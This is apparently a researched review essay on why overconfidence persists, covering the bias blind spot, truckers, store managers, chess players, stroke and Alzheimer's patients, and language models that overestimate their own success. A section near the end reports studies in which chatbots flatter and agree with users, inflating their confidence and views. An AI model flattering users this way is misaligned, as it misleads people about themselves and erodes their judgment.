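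In a later study, Irene Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) found that more than 85% of over 600 Americans considered themselves less biased than the average American, and only one person claimed to be more biased. As with the professors who rated themselves above their colleagues, the answers do not show which people were wrong.

Pronin, Lin and Ross also tested how people respond when they learn about a bias they have probably just shown. They asked students to compare themselves with others on various good and bad qualities, then explained that most people rate themselves too favourably in such comparisons. Of the students who had rated themselves better than average, 63% said their ratings had been accurate, and another 13% said they had been too modest. Many of these students could have been right, but the explanation gave each of them a reason for doubt, and most still did not say they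 had rated themselves too favourably.

Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the 2002 studies with 969 people, after publicly committing to their methods, and again found that people rated themselves as less biased than others. The original study had suggested that people do not do this for ordinary shortcomings such as procrastination. In the replication they did, but the gap between how they rated themselves and others was larger for biases.

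### Looking inward and finding nothing

Pronin and colleagues attribute the blind spot partly to people checking themselves for bias by examining their own thoughts. A manager might wonder whether she favours a plan to reorganise the sales team because she likes Jane, who proposed it. She remembers that the forecasts seemed careful and the costs reasonable, and she finds no thought like "I approve of this because Jane is charming", so she concludes that she is being fair. But she would have found the same thoughts if her liking for Jane had made the forecasts seem careful.

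Psychologists call this misplaced trust in one's own thoughts the introspection illusion. Other people cannot know what the manager is thinking, so they judge her by what she does. If she has approved every plan of Jane's and rejected similar ones from others, they may suspect favouritism. Pronin and colleagues cite earlier work by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people explaining their own behaviour often give the same explanations, right or wrong, as observers who know only what happened, so having access to one's own thoughts helps less than it seems to.

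The illusion could make a blind spot last. As with closed-mindedness, finding no sign of bias is poor evidence of being free of it. But if the manager thinks a biased person would notice the bias half the time, she will treat each check that finds no bias as doubling the odds that she is fair. If she starts at even odds, checks herself three times and finds nothing each time, she will end up 89% sure of her fairness without having learned anything. A conscientious person who checks often would therefore become more confident than someone who never checks.

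Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler (2007) tested the explanation in several ways. To check whether observers see more bias only because they don't know what the other person was thinking, they recorded people saying aloud whatever came to mind as they considered whether bias had affected their answers, and played the recordings to others. The speakers mostly convinced themselves, but not the listeners, that they had not been biased. People also thought that they should rely on introspection when judging their own bias, but that others should not.

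In another experiment, Pronin and Kugler had people read an article about how much unconscious processes influence judgment. Afterwards, these people no longer claimed to be less biased than others. This supports the explanation, because the article gave them a reason to distrust the way they checked their own fairness, without criticising their fairness itself. However, they might have only temporarily gone along with the article.

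### Claiming objectivity after using a biased method

The manager does not know that her liking for Jane affects her judgment, but the participants in *People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies* could hardly miss the source of their bias. Katherine Hansen and colleagues (2014) asked them to rate the quality of paintings. Some used a method designed to be fair, while others looked at the artists' names first, so they knew which paintings were supposedly by famous artists. Those who used the names admitted that this was a biased way to judge, and it did affect their ratings, but they still claimed that their ratings were relatively objective.

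In one experiment, people also predicted beforehand how much the method would bias them. After using it, they considered themselves more objective than they had expected to be. The experiment is unusual among studies of the blind spot because it measured the same people before and after they made their judgments. The introspection illusion plausibly explains the change. Before rating the paintings, people could only use what they knew about the method to predict their bias. Afterwards, they could remember noticing the colours and the composition, and they may have taken those memories as proof that the names had not influenced them.

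A wish to seem fair could produce the same change. Either way, the belief grew stronger when it should have weakened, although the experiment tracked it for only one session.

### Whether the blind spot keeps other biases in place

If people need to notice a bias before they can correct it, those with a smaller blind spot should be less biased. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, tested this with well-known errors of reasoning, such as anchoring, and found that people who recognised their own susceptibility were no better at avoiding the errors. More intelligent people's blind spots were no smaller, and if anything slightly larger. The blind spot therefore differs from the ignorance of grammar that Kruger and Dunning describe, where greater skill brings greater awareness.

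These results count against the idea that the blind spot does much to keep other biases in place, but they do not rule it out. People might need both to admit a bias and to know how to correct it, in which case admitting it alone would make no difference. Similarly, Wilder could apologise for errors in his textbook without finding them.

Scopelliti and colleagues provide some evidence for this possibility. They developed a questionnaire to measure the size of a person's blind spot, and people who took it twice got similar results. The size of the blind spot had little to do with intelligence or decision-making skill. But people with larger blind spots gave less weight to other people's advice and gained less from training designed to reduce a different bias. People who think they have little bias to correct have less reason to listen to advice or training.

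People who learn less from correction are not already worse at making decisions, possibly because few people ever receive corrective training, so a reluctance to learn from it makes little difference. Advice is common, but it is not always better than a person's own judgment. The findings are also correlations, so some other trait, such as stubbornness, might lead people both to deny their biases and to ignore advice. The similar scores on the repeated questionnaire do not establish that the blind spot sustains itself, because it could last for other reasons.

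### Attempts to reduce the blind spot

Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, followed people for longer than most researchers have. In one experiment, people either played a computer game or watched a video about the bias blind spot and two other biases. Players made judgments, saw where they had been biased and practiced doing better. A second experiment used the same two methods to teach people about three different biases. Across both experiments, the games reduced the biases by at least 31% immediately and 23% two months later, while the videos reduced them by at least 18% and 19%.

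These figures combine several biases, so they do not show how much the blind spot alone shrank, but they suggest that training can have a lasting effect. Elga knew the research on overconfidence well and still forgot about it when he had to make dinner. The games may have worked better because players discovered errors in their own answers, while Elga had only read about other people's errors.

Because the training both made people aware of their biases and taught them to avoid those biases, it cannot show whether denying a bias helps preserve it. To test that, researchers would have to change how much bias people see in a judgment without changing the judgment itself. Begum Celiktutan, Romain Cadario and Carey Morewedge (2024) came close to doing this in *People See More of Their Biases in Algorithms*. They had people make a series of decisions and then showed them the decisions again, presenting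 them to some people as their own and to others as the output of a computer program trained on their decisions.

People saw more bias in decisions they thought a program had made than in identical decisions they thought were their own, even when the researchers paid them to give their true opinion. People with larger blind spots were the most likely to do this. When they had a chance to correct the decisions, people were also more likely to remove the bias from those they attributed to the program. They were therefore able to see and correct the bias. They may have done so less often in their own decisions partly because people dislike looking inconsistent.

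## Feedback from work and from other people over time

Few of the experiments described so far followed anyone for more than a month or two. Outside the laboratory, many people get feedback on their performance for years. A truck driver learns every week how far she has driven, and a tournament chess player can look up his rating whenever he likes. If repeated feedback gradually corrects a false view of oneself, these people should by now see their own performance accurately.

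### Two years of weekly predictions

Hoffman and Burks (2020), in *Worker overconfidence*, followed 895 newly trained drivers at a large American trucking company for up to two years. The company paid by the mile, so the drivers had good reason to watch their mileage. Each week, the drivers were asked on the truck's computer how many paid miles they expected to drive in the next pay week. The researchers promised not to show the answers to the company.

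At first the drivers predicted about 500 miles a week too many, roughly a quarter of what they actually drove. After 100 weeks, they still predicted 150 to 200 too many. They did take their results into account, raising their predictions when their average mileage rose and giving that average more weight the longer they had been driving. Their predictions were too high in 65% of weeks and too low in 35%. Some drivers were accurate on average, while others were far off.

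Weather, traffic and slow unloading make mileage vary a lot from week to week, so even a perfect reasoner would need time to learn. Suppose that a new driver expects to average 500 miles a week more than she will. Her uncertainty about her average has a standard deviation of 300 miles, and her weekly mileage varies around its average with a standard deviation of 700. By Bayes' rule, the share of her error that remains after n weeks is, on average:

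share remaining = r / (r + n), where r = 700² / 300² = 5.4

If she thinks that luck makes her weeks vary three times as much as they do, r becomes 49.

| Weeks of driving | Miles too high, judging luck correctly | Miles too high, overestimating luck threefold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 10 | 176 | 415 |
| 50 | 49 | 247 |
| 100 | 26 | 164 |

These standard deviations are invented, but the last column resembles what the real drivers did. Hoffman and Burks fitted a more detailed model to the drivers' predictions and decisions to quit, and also found that the drivers learned much more slowly than Bayes' rule implies. A driver who forgot her bad weeks would show much the same pattern as one who blamed them on luck, so the slow decline does not show whether the drivers wanted to think well of themselves.

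The drivers might also have reported what they hoped for rather than what they expected. Hoffman and Burks tested this with 272 drivers at a second company. They offered randomly chosen drivers up to $10 a week for accurate predictions, and later offered some up to $50. Neither payment had a detectable effect. The drivers overpredicted by about 250 miles on average, and given the uncertainty in the estimates, the $10 payment could have removed up to 131 of those miles and the $50 payment up to 181. Reporting hopes may therefore explain some of the overprediction, but not all of it.

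The researchers also told some of these drivers that truckers tend to overpredict. Those drivers lowered their predictions somewhat, but the effect seemed to fade. At the first company, nobody told drivers how far off their own earlier predictions had been.

### Who stays in the job

Drivers who quit drop out of the study, which could make overconfidence look more persistent than it is. Suppose 100 drivers each start by predicting 500 miles too many. Within a year, 60 of them learn to predict their mileage accurately and half of those quit, while the other 40 learn nothing and stay. The average error of the original 100 has fallen to 200 miles, but the average among the 70 who remain is 286.

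Among real drivers with similar records, one who predicted 100 more miles was about 6% less likely to quit. Hoffman and Burks found a similar gap between predictions and mileage when they looked only at drivers who stayed for at least 75 weeks, so departures alone do not explain why the average fell so slowly. But some of these drivers may have stayed because they were slow to learn, and those who left may have learned faster. The average response rate was only 28%, although statistical corrections for this made little difference.

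A driver who stays because she overrates herself keeps receiving evidence against her belief. But her employer may benefit from that belief. In a simulation by Hoffman and Burks, drivers who judged themselves correctly were moderately better off because they made better decisions about quitting. The company earned substantially less, because it pays for drivers' training and loses that money when they leave. It therefore has little financial reason to correct drivers' beliefs, even though it has the records to do so.

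### Managers who misremember their rank

Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied 239 managers in a chain of food and drink stores. Every quarter, the chain ranks its managers on profits, sales growth, customer service and a superior's review. It sends them the full table, and a senior manager discusses the results with each of them. The typical bonus is about 22% of a manager's base salary for the quarter. In late 2015, the researchers asked the managers to predict which fifth of the next ranking they would finish in, and offered about $22 for a correct prediction.

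Of the managers who answered, 47% predicted a higher fifth than they reached and 17% a lower one. But a reasonable prediction can turn out wrong through bad luck, so Huffman and colleagues also used each manager's previous eight results to calculate what the manager should have expected. Among the 77 managers with long enough records, 48% were more optimistic than this calculation and 21% were more pessimistic. On average they placed themselves about half a fifth too high. The researchers then tested whether private information that the rankings might not capture, such as knowing about a coming change at the store, could explain the predictions. It could not, even when they assumed the form of private information that best fitted the predictions.

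Each manager made only one prediction, so the study cannot show how any individual's confidence changed over time. But managers with at least two years' experience were no more accurate than newer ones. They were right 35% of the time, compared with 36% for the newer managers. The researchers calculated that two years of rankings should be enough to correct even extreme overconfidence. Selection is also less of a problem here than among the truckers, because overconfident managers were not significantly more likely to stay.

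The managers also had to recall their rank in an earlier quarter, which they had learned roughly two months earlier. An answer within ten places of the correct rank earned $1.50. Of those who answered, 56% remembered a better rank than they had achieved and 24% a worse one, and on average they recalled a rank more than 30 places too high. The top managers remembered accurately. If the others had forgotten and guessed near the middle, middle-ranked managers should have erred equally in both directions, but they erred mostly upward.

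Managers with flattering memories were more likely to make overconfident predictions, which fits Bénabou and Tirole's model of selective memory. But overconfidence could also distort memory. A manager who is sure he is among the best may infer his forgotten rank from that belief, then treat the inferred rank as a reason for confidence, so that the belief helps to sustain itself. A generally cheerful person might also guess high about both the past and the future. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could remind a random half of the managers of their true rank and see whether their next predictions fell.

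Bénabou and Tirole's model also depends on whether people know that their memories are biased in their favour. Huffman and colleagues matched each manager to the version of a memory model that best fitted his or her prediction. On this basis, 40% seemed to distort their memories without realising it, 31% seemed to distort them but allow for it, and 29% seemed to remember accurately. These figures depend heavily on the model, since nobody asked the managers how far they trusted their memories.

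These overconfident managers performed about as well overall as their colleagues, with signs of higher profits and worse customer service. A manager who overrates himself may therefore never have a quarter bad enough to make him reconsider.

### Chess players who know their ratings

Chess leaves less to memory. Heck, Benjamin, Simons and Chabris (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 tournament players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years. All had public ratings. In the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings gives the score that each can expect, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half:

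expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is a player's own rating minus the opponent's. Equal players can each expect 0.5. On average, the players in the survey claimed to be 89 points better than their ratings. A player who was right about this would expect a score of 0.625 against someone with the same official rating, or five points for every three the opponent won. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, about 60% thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high.

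Some of them could have been right. A rating is based on past games, so it lags behind a child who is improving quickly. But a gap like this should not last long for someone who plays regularly. After each game, a player's rating changes by a multiple of the difference between her actual and expected scores. With a multiple of 20, which is common for established players, someone underrated by 89 points gains about 2.5 points per game against equally rated opponents. About half the gap disappears within 25 games.

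The players may also have been thinking of how good they would soon become. Heck and colleagues therefore checked their ratings a year later, and only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the level they had claimed. This is strong evidence against both explanations for most of these players, but weaker evidence for those who played few rated games that year.

The weakest players overrated themselves most, while the best were accurate. In APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, David Dunning attributes this to a lack of expertise, as he did with the grammar tests, but that explanation seems less complete here. A weak player may not recognise a bad move, but she can read her rating without judging her own moves. To keep overrating herself, she has to believe that her rating understates her ability.

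The survey measured confidence only once and did not vary the feedback, so it cannot establish what keeps the players overconfident. It also reached only people who still belonged to chess organisations, so it may have missed players who gave up the game after accepting that they would never be as good as they had hoped.

Clear ratings seem to help people judge who is better than whom, though people can still overestimate their own results. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in tournaments*, asked poker and chess players to forecast how they would do compared with their competitors. The poker players, who face more luck and know less about their opponents, made forecasts that were in effect random guesses with an upward bias. The chess players, who have ratings, also guessed too high, but their forecasts did help predict their results.

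### Thirteen exams in one course

Students can remain overconfident even after many exams. Foster, Was and colleagues (2017), in *Even after Thirteen Class Exams, Students Are Still Overconfident*, tested whether too little practice explains overconfidence by comparing students' predictions with their results across thirteen exams. The researchers also considered whether students make too little use of what they know about their earlier marks. A much smaller study, *Exam Overconfidence and Exam Performance Over Time*, followed 71 undergraduates through two exams and found that their overconfidence may have decreased somewhat, but two exams are little evidence of what happens over a whole course.

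*Unskilled and unaware in the classroom* provides better evidence of a motive. In three studies, students' predictions of their exam grades leaned strongly toward the grades they wanted. This could be reasonable a week before an exam, because a student who wants a high grade may intend to work harder than last time. But the same bias appeared in predictions that students made immediately after an exam, when more work could no longer help, and it appeared across all four exams of a semester.

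People can predict too high a mark without having a false view of their ability. The experienced bridge players in *Unskilled and optimistic* knew how good they were compared with their regular opponents, but the weaker ones still overestimated how well they would do in the next session. Similarly, a student may know that she usually gets 65% but expect 75% this time. She could make this mistake thirteen times while describing her record correctly. Repeatedly predicting too high a mark is therefore weaker evidence of self-deception about ability than the chess players' claims about how good they already were.

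More feedback can also make people less confident when they are right. In *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 69 medical residents diagnosed twelve cases, and about half of them received feedback. Overall, those who received feedback were no better at judging their own accuracy than those who didn't. They were less confident in their correct diagnoses, but about as confident in their incorrect ones.

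### Bad news that people keep to themselves

People can see their mileage or chess rating for themselves, but a manager usually has to rely on others to learn that she interrupts or that her jokes offend. In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser showed that people are reluctant to pass on bad news even when it is not their fault. In their experiment, students took a telephone message asking another student to call home about some good or bad news. The students who took the message were much more willing to mention that the news was good than that it was bad.

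Charles Bond and Evan Anderson (1987) studied why people hesitate to give bad news. In their experiment, participants told another person how he had done on an intelligence test. They took about twice as long to report a failure as a success when he could see them, but the delay disappeared when he couldn't. This suggests that people hesitate partly because of how they will look, and not only because they feel bad for the other person.

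People can be surprisingly reluctant to give feedback. Nicole Abi-Esber and colleagues (2022) had researchers conduct a survey while wearing an obvious mark on their faces, such as lipstick or food. Fewer than 3% of the people who noticed the mark mentioned it. In further experiments, people underestimated how much others wanted such feedback. Even when managers do criticise employees, the employees may not fully understand the criticism. Michael Schaerer and colleagues (2018) found that employees understood negative feedback as less negative than their managers thought they did.

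People misread silence when they don't realise how informative it can be. Suppose a colleague praises nine out of ten good reports, criticises only one in five bad ones, and otherwise says nothing. Silence then follows 10% of good reports and 80% of bad ones, so it is eight times as likely after a bad report. A writer who was 50% confident that her report was good should drop to 11% when she hears nothing, but she will stay at 50% if she thinks silence is uninformative.

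A person's self-view can also contribute to the silence. If a manager is so sure of her judgment that she argues with every critic, her staff may stop criticising her, and she may take their silence as agreement. The experiments on withheld news do not test this, because they involved strangers and single messages.

Candid feedback might not correct everyone either. *Computer Self-Efficacy and Reactions to Feedback* found that, compared with neutral feedback, positive or negative feedback from instructors did not clearly change overconfident students' beliefs about their computer skills or their performance. Inaccurate feedback does not always distort people's self-assessment, though. *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers’ self-efficacy* found that feedback out of line with student teachers' performance affected their confidence in what they could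 do, but not how accurately they judged their work. How far they had overrated or underrated their work before best predicted how far they did so later.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

Chatbots often praise people whose faults friends may merely keep quiet about. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. They then varied how much a chatbot flattered its users in two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. After flattering responses, people were more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

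In three experiments with 3,285 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that short conversations with agreeable chatbots made participants' political views more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated themselves further above average on qualities such as intelligence and empathy. They thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. This is what we would expect from Kelly's account of bias, in which people judge a source by comparing it with their own opinion.

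Praise from a source that praises nearly everything is weak evidence. Suppose a writer is 50% confident that her draft is good, and she believes a chatbot would praise 90% of good drafts and 50% of weak ones. Given that belief, three independent compliments from the chatbot should raise her confidence to 85%. But if the chatbot actually praises every draft, each compliment has a likelihood ratio of 1, and she is overconfident because she thinks the chatbot is more selective than it is. Her confidence should still be 50%.

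A chatbot can produce the same effect without compliments, by choosing examples that fit what the user already thinks. Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to find the rule behind sets of numbers such as 2, 4, 6, with help from an AI model. The model with its ordinary settings hindered discovery and raised people's confidence about as much as a version told to flatter them. Participants who saw random examples of the true rule discovered it about five times as often.

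In all of these studies, the researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of responses, so the responses caused the differences in confidence. It is less clear how long the added confidence lasts, because the conversations were short. People's preference for flattering chatbots could keep an inflated view of themselves in place if they return to those chatbots and stop asking anyone else. To test whether the inflated view leads people to choose flattering chatbots, researchers would have to raise some people's opinion of themselves by other means and see which chatbot they chose.

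### When other people reward the false view

Besides failing to correct an inflated self-view, other people may give a person a reason to keep it. In 1976, the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. A man who knows he is exaggerating may look nervous or contradict himself, which is less likely if he believes his own claims.

Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele (2019) tested the idea in *Deception and Self-Deception*. Participants took a difficult test, and some then learned they could earn money by convincing other people, in a short face-to-face meeting, that they had done well. Before the meeting, everyone privately estimated their chance of having been among the best. Those who expected to have to persuade someone were more overconfident. Huffman and colleagues cite this result as laboratory evidence that people form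 beliefs that suit their goals.

To test whether confidence makes people more persuasive, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave the participants feedback that was partly random. Two people with the same score could therefore receive different feedback and end up with different opinions of themselves. Participants who became more confident because of the random part of their feedback were also more persuasive. This is better evidence than a simple correlation, which could arise because persuasive people gain confidence from their past successes.

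Experiments therefore support both halves of Trivers's idea, at least for brief meetings with strangers who could not check the claims. Shakti Lamba and Vivek Nityananda (2014) followed students in new tutorial groups for six weeks. Students who overrated themselves received higher ratings from their classmates than their marks justified, both at the start and after six weeks. But this was not an experiment, and some students may have had a manner that impressed both themselves and their classmates.

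Overconfident people may lose their advantage once others can check their claims, but the evidence is mixed. In a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, mock jurors at first found a confident witness more believable than a hesitant one. When both turned out to have made a mistake, the jurors trusted the confident witness less if the hesitant one had been unsure about the point she got wrong. Jessica Kennedy, Cameron Anderson and Don Moore (2013) found that overconfident people did not lose standing in their groups when others learned how they had actually performed.

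Where self-deception goes unpunished, people can also mistake its rewards for evidence that their belief is true. Suppose a man sincerely exaggerates his skill at an interview and gets the job as a result. He may reasonably take the offer as a sign that he is good, although his own confidence helped persuade the employer. Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment showed the first step, that confidence makes people more persuasive, but it ended before the participants could mistake their success for proof of ability.

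### What kind of feedback corrects people

Clear results help, but chess players still overrate themselves despite getting some of the clearest feedback available. Frequent results don't always remove the error either, since the truckers had about a hundred of them and corrected perhaps two thirds of theirs.

*Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that extensive practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that life seldom provides such practice. It cites a 1977 study in which Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when American weather forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time. It also cites a 1987 study in which Gideon Keren found that expert bridge players were similarly accurate about their chances of making a contract (the number of tricks they had undertaken to win), while amateurs were overconfident.

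A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain soon learns whether it rained, and can check many past forecasts against the weather. A chess player learns whether he won, but he probably never wrote down what he had expected. Truckers learned their mileage, but nobody compared it with their predictions. People in the answer-key experiments did compare each prediction with their score, which may be why they lost most of their excess confidence after two honest tests. This is not the whole explanation, because students can make the same comparison after every exam. Forecasters also have an easier task in one respect, since rain does not reflect on their intelligence.

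There is less evidence about how the harm from being wrong affects self-deception. On Mele's theory, people should demand more evidence for a flattering belief when being wrong would hurt them. The managers lost little by overrating themselves, and chess players lose nothing by claiming an extra 89 points, which fits the theory. But paying truckers for accuracy had no detectable effect, though even $50 a week may be too little to test the theory properly.

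A trucking company could test feedback and payment for accuracy in one experiment. It could show a random half of its drivers their last prediction beside the miles they actually drove, and pay a random half of each group enough for accurate predictions that they would care about getting them right. The researchers would also need to keep asking drivers who quit how they rated their own ability, because those drivers may be the ones who learned to judge it more accurately.

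## Unaware patients and overconfident language models

The truckers, managers and chess players may all have wanted to think well of themselves, so it is hard to tell how much of their overconfidence depended on that wish. One way to find out is to look at false self-models where the wish is doubtful or absent. Some patients do not know which abilities they have lost to a stroke or dementia. Language models, computer programs that produce text and can carry out tasks such as programming, often overestimate how well they will do. Without a motive, these cases are not self-deception as defined at the start, but they can still show whether a false self-model needs a motive to last.

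### How long patients stay unaware

Anosognosia is unawareness of one's own disability or illness after brain damage or disease. The neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the term in 1914 for patients who did not know that one side of their body was paralysed. Such a patient may try to raise her left arm, fail, and still insist that it works.

This kind of unawareness usually passes. In *Anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2010), Vocat, Staub and colleagues studied 58 people in Lausanne and Geneva whose left arm was weak or paralysed after a stroke in the right half of the brain.

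| Time after the stroke | Patients examined | Clearly unaware |
|---|---|---|
| About 3 days | 50 | 32% |
| About 1 week | 44 | 18% |
| Over 6 months | 19 | 5% |

Only 14 patients took part all three times, so the table does not follow the same group throughout. Of the 19 who took part the third time, five had regained almost normal strength. One of the other 14 was still unaware of the weakness.

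The patients also rated how well they could do four everyday tasks, such as combing their hair and opening a bottle. In the first days after the stroke, 69% overrated what they could do with the affected arm before trying the tasks, 54% did so just after trying, and 47% did so 15 minutes later. A week after the stroke, the figures were 52%, 53% and 55%, so trying and failing no longer made much difference. The average overestimate was then 1.7 points out of 10 before the attempt, 1.3 just after it and 1.7 15 minutes later, though the dip could be due to chance. No patient overrated the healthy hand in the one-handed tasks, so general optimism cannot explain the errors.

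### Sticking to a wrong guess

In *The riddle of anosognosia*, Vocat, Saj and Vuilleumier (2013) tested whether unaware patients have trouble revising beliefs in general. Participants guessed a word from increasingly informative clues, giving an answer and rating their confidence after each one. For example, a patient might guess "horse" after the clue "it has four legs" and still answer "horse" after the next clue, "it is made of wood".

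The unaware patients were overconfident compared with healthy people and with brain-damaged patients who knew about their disability when there were not yet enough clues to determine the answer. They also often kept a guess that a new clue contradicted. Poor memory or reasoning did not explain this, and all the patients found the answer once the last clue gave them full information.

These patients had little reason to care whether the answer was a horse or a table, so they could cling to a false belief without wishing it to be true. But the final clue did correct them, and a motionless arm seems at least as clear as any clue. Vocat and colleagues therefore suggest that difficulty revising beliefs causes anosognosia only when combined with other deficits, such as losing the sense of where one's arm is. A patient who cannot feel her arm and pays little attention to her left side has much weaker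 evidence than her doctor that the arm isn't moving.

The earlier Swiss study gives this explanation mixed support. Patients who had lost their sense of position and also neglected the left side were more often unaware of their paralysis than patients with only one of these problems or neither. But this unawareness was unrelated to how well patients predicted how many words they could list in a minute. If the unaware patients had a general difficulty revising beliefs about themselves, they should have misjudged this too.

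A narrower difficulty may explain the patients' unawareness better. *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* tested how 26 patients with right-hemisphere strokes revised beliefs about their movements. Neglect of one side did not seem to stop patients from registering an error they had just made, but it did seem to affect how far they used the error to revise their beliefs about what they could do. Such a patient might admit that she failed to clap a moment ago and still expect to clap tomorrow, much as Don could admit that he was wrong about one paper without doubting how he reads criticism.

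### Watching oneself from outside

In 2009, Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues showed a patient a video of herself, and she became aware of her paralysis. The blog post *another perspective on anosognosia* (2014) describes her recovery of awareness as total and permanent. *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer’s Disease* reports that two more patients regained awareness in the same way, 15 and 89 days after their strokes.

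The three cases had no comparison group, so the patients may have recovered spontaneously. This is less likely for the patient at 89 days, because most patients who recover awareness do so much sooner. The *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* also found promising results for video and for treatments that confront patients with the difference between what they intended and what happened. Some other treatments had only brief or minimal effects.

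A video may work because it avoids the damaged part of the process that monitors movement. Normally, the brain predicts a movement and checks the prediction against what the body does. *Understanding motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* suggests that patients falsely experience a movement because damage has impaired this check. A patient watching a recording sees her arm as she would see somebody else's. Nathan's story let David see his own conduct in a similar way, although David had no brain damage.

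The false belief may also help sustain itself, even if brain damage caused it. According to the blog post, unaware patients often refuse treatment or do not engage in therapy. A patient who sees nothing wrong with her arm has little reason to attend sessions that would show her otherwise.

### Whether some patients do not want to know

Weinstein and Kahn argued in the 1950s that patients unconsciously deny their paralysis to protect themselves from distress. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* describes how they asked relatives and close associates what the patients had been like before the illness. Patients who were unaware of their disability had more often coped with problems by denying them. But the relatives and associates gave these accounts after the patients fell ill, so the patients' denial may have influenced what they remembered.

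Vocat and colleagues list several reasons to doubt that denial is the main cause in most cases:

- People paralysed by damage to nerves outside the brain are almost never unaware of it, though their paralysis can be just as distressing.
- A patient may deny one disability and admit another.
- Stimulating the balance organs in the inner ear can make the denial disappear for a while, which is hard to explain if a wish sustains it.
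- Several later studies found no particular personality type among unaware patients, and the Swiss study found no link with optimism or mood.

Some patients seem to know more than they admit. For instance, they say they can walk but stay in bed. This resembles Davidson's picture of a person who keeps an unwelcome thought out of view, but it could also happen because one brain system is damaged while another still has accurate information.

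Emotion does appear to affect patients' awareness of their paralysis. In *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014) induced positive and negative feelings in unaware patients and compared them with ten patients whose awareness was normal. Negative feelings improved the unaware patients' awareness, but positive feelings did not. If patients were protecting themselves from distress, one might expect them to deny more when upset. A low mood could instead have made their failures easier to recall, as in the model of Kőszegi and colleagues.

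The dispute continues, and *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025) still includes psychological denial among the possible explanations, along with several that involve no motive. The causes probably differ between patients, so a wish may contribute to some cases even if it cannot explain most of them.

### A self-view that stops changing

Many people with Alzheimer's disease are unaware of how much their memory or other abilities have declined. One explanation, called the petrified self, is that they no longer store new facts about themselves and so rely on what they knew before the illness. *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* (Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi, 2020) reviews the evidence for this idea. It also considers the role of frontal lobe damage, so memory loss may not be the whole explanation.

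Suppose a woman is 90% sure that she can still manage her money, and that a given mistake is three times as likely if she can't. Like the learner at the start, she should be 75% sure after one mistake and 25% sure after three. But if she forgets each mistake before she makes the next, she goes back to 90% every time and never falls below 75%. So she may be wrong about herself for years even though she reacts sensibly to every mistake.

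Unlike the student who hides bad marks from herself, she would forget a success just as quickly. She overrates herself only because her abilities have declined since she formed her view of them. If she had become better with money, the same memory loss would make her underrate herself. Because Alzheimer's disease gets worse over time, we have less reason to expect her awareness to return than a stroke patient's.

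### Language models that predict their own success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to complete each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then checked whether they did. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Among the Claude models, the more capable ones overestimated less, but the other two families showed no such trend.

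A second experiment tested what models learn from failure. Each model received nine job offers in a row, and the researchers ran 512 such sequences. The model could decline a job, or accept it and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. Earlier offers and results stayed in the model's input. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. A model that accepted every job would earn nothing on average, while one with perfect self-knowledge would accept only the jobs it could do and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

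GPT 4.1 hardly changed its predictions, kept accepting almost as many jobs, and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its predictions somewhat and by the fifth offer was accepting only about half the jobs, so its earnings rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more by the ninth offer than at the first. They improved mainly by accepting fewer jobs, and became only slightly better at telling good ones from bad. Every model still predicted success more than half the time.

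Some of that remaining optimism can be reasonable. Suppose a model expects to solve 80% of tasks and gives this estimate as much weight as ten earlier results. After four successes and four failures, Bayes' rule lowers its estimate only to (8 + 4) / (10 + 8), or 67%. A model that normally solves more than half of such tasks would also start out too high here, because the researchers had chosen the tasks to make its success rate 50%. But GPT 4.1 hardly changed its estimate at all, which would be reasonable only if it had far more evidence for its first estimate.

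Working on a task did not reliably make models more realistic either. In a third experiment, ten models tried to fix 499 real software problems and predicted their success after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on those they failed to solve.

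In the job experiment, models' predictions were closely related to which offers they accepted, and their choices were roughly rational given those predictions. This suggests that models' stated probabilities reflect whatever guides their behaviour, whether or not that counts as belief.

### Tests of newer models

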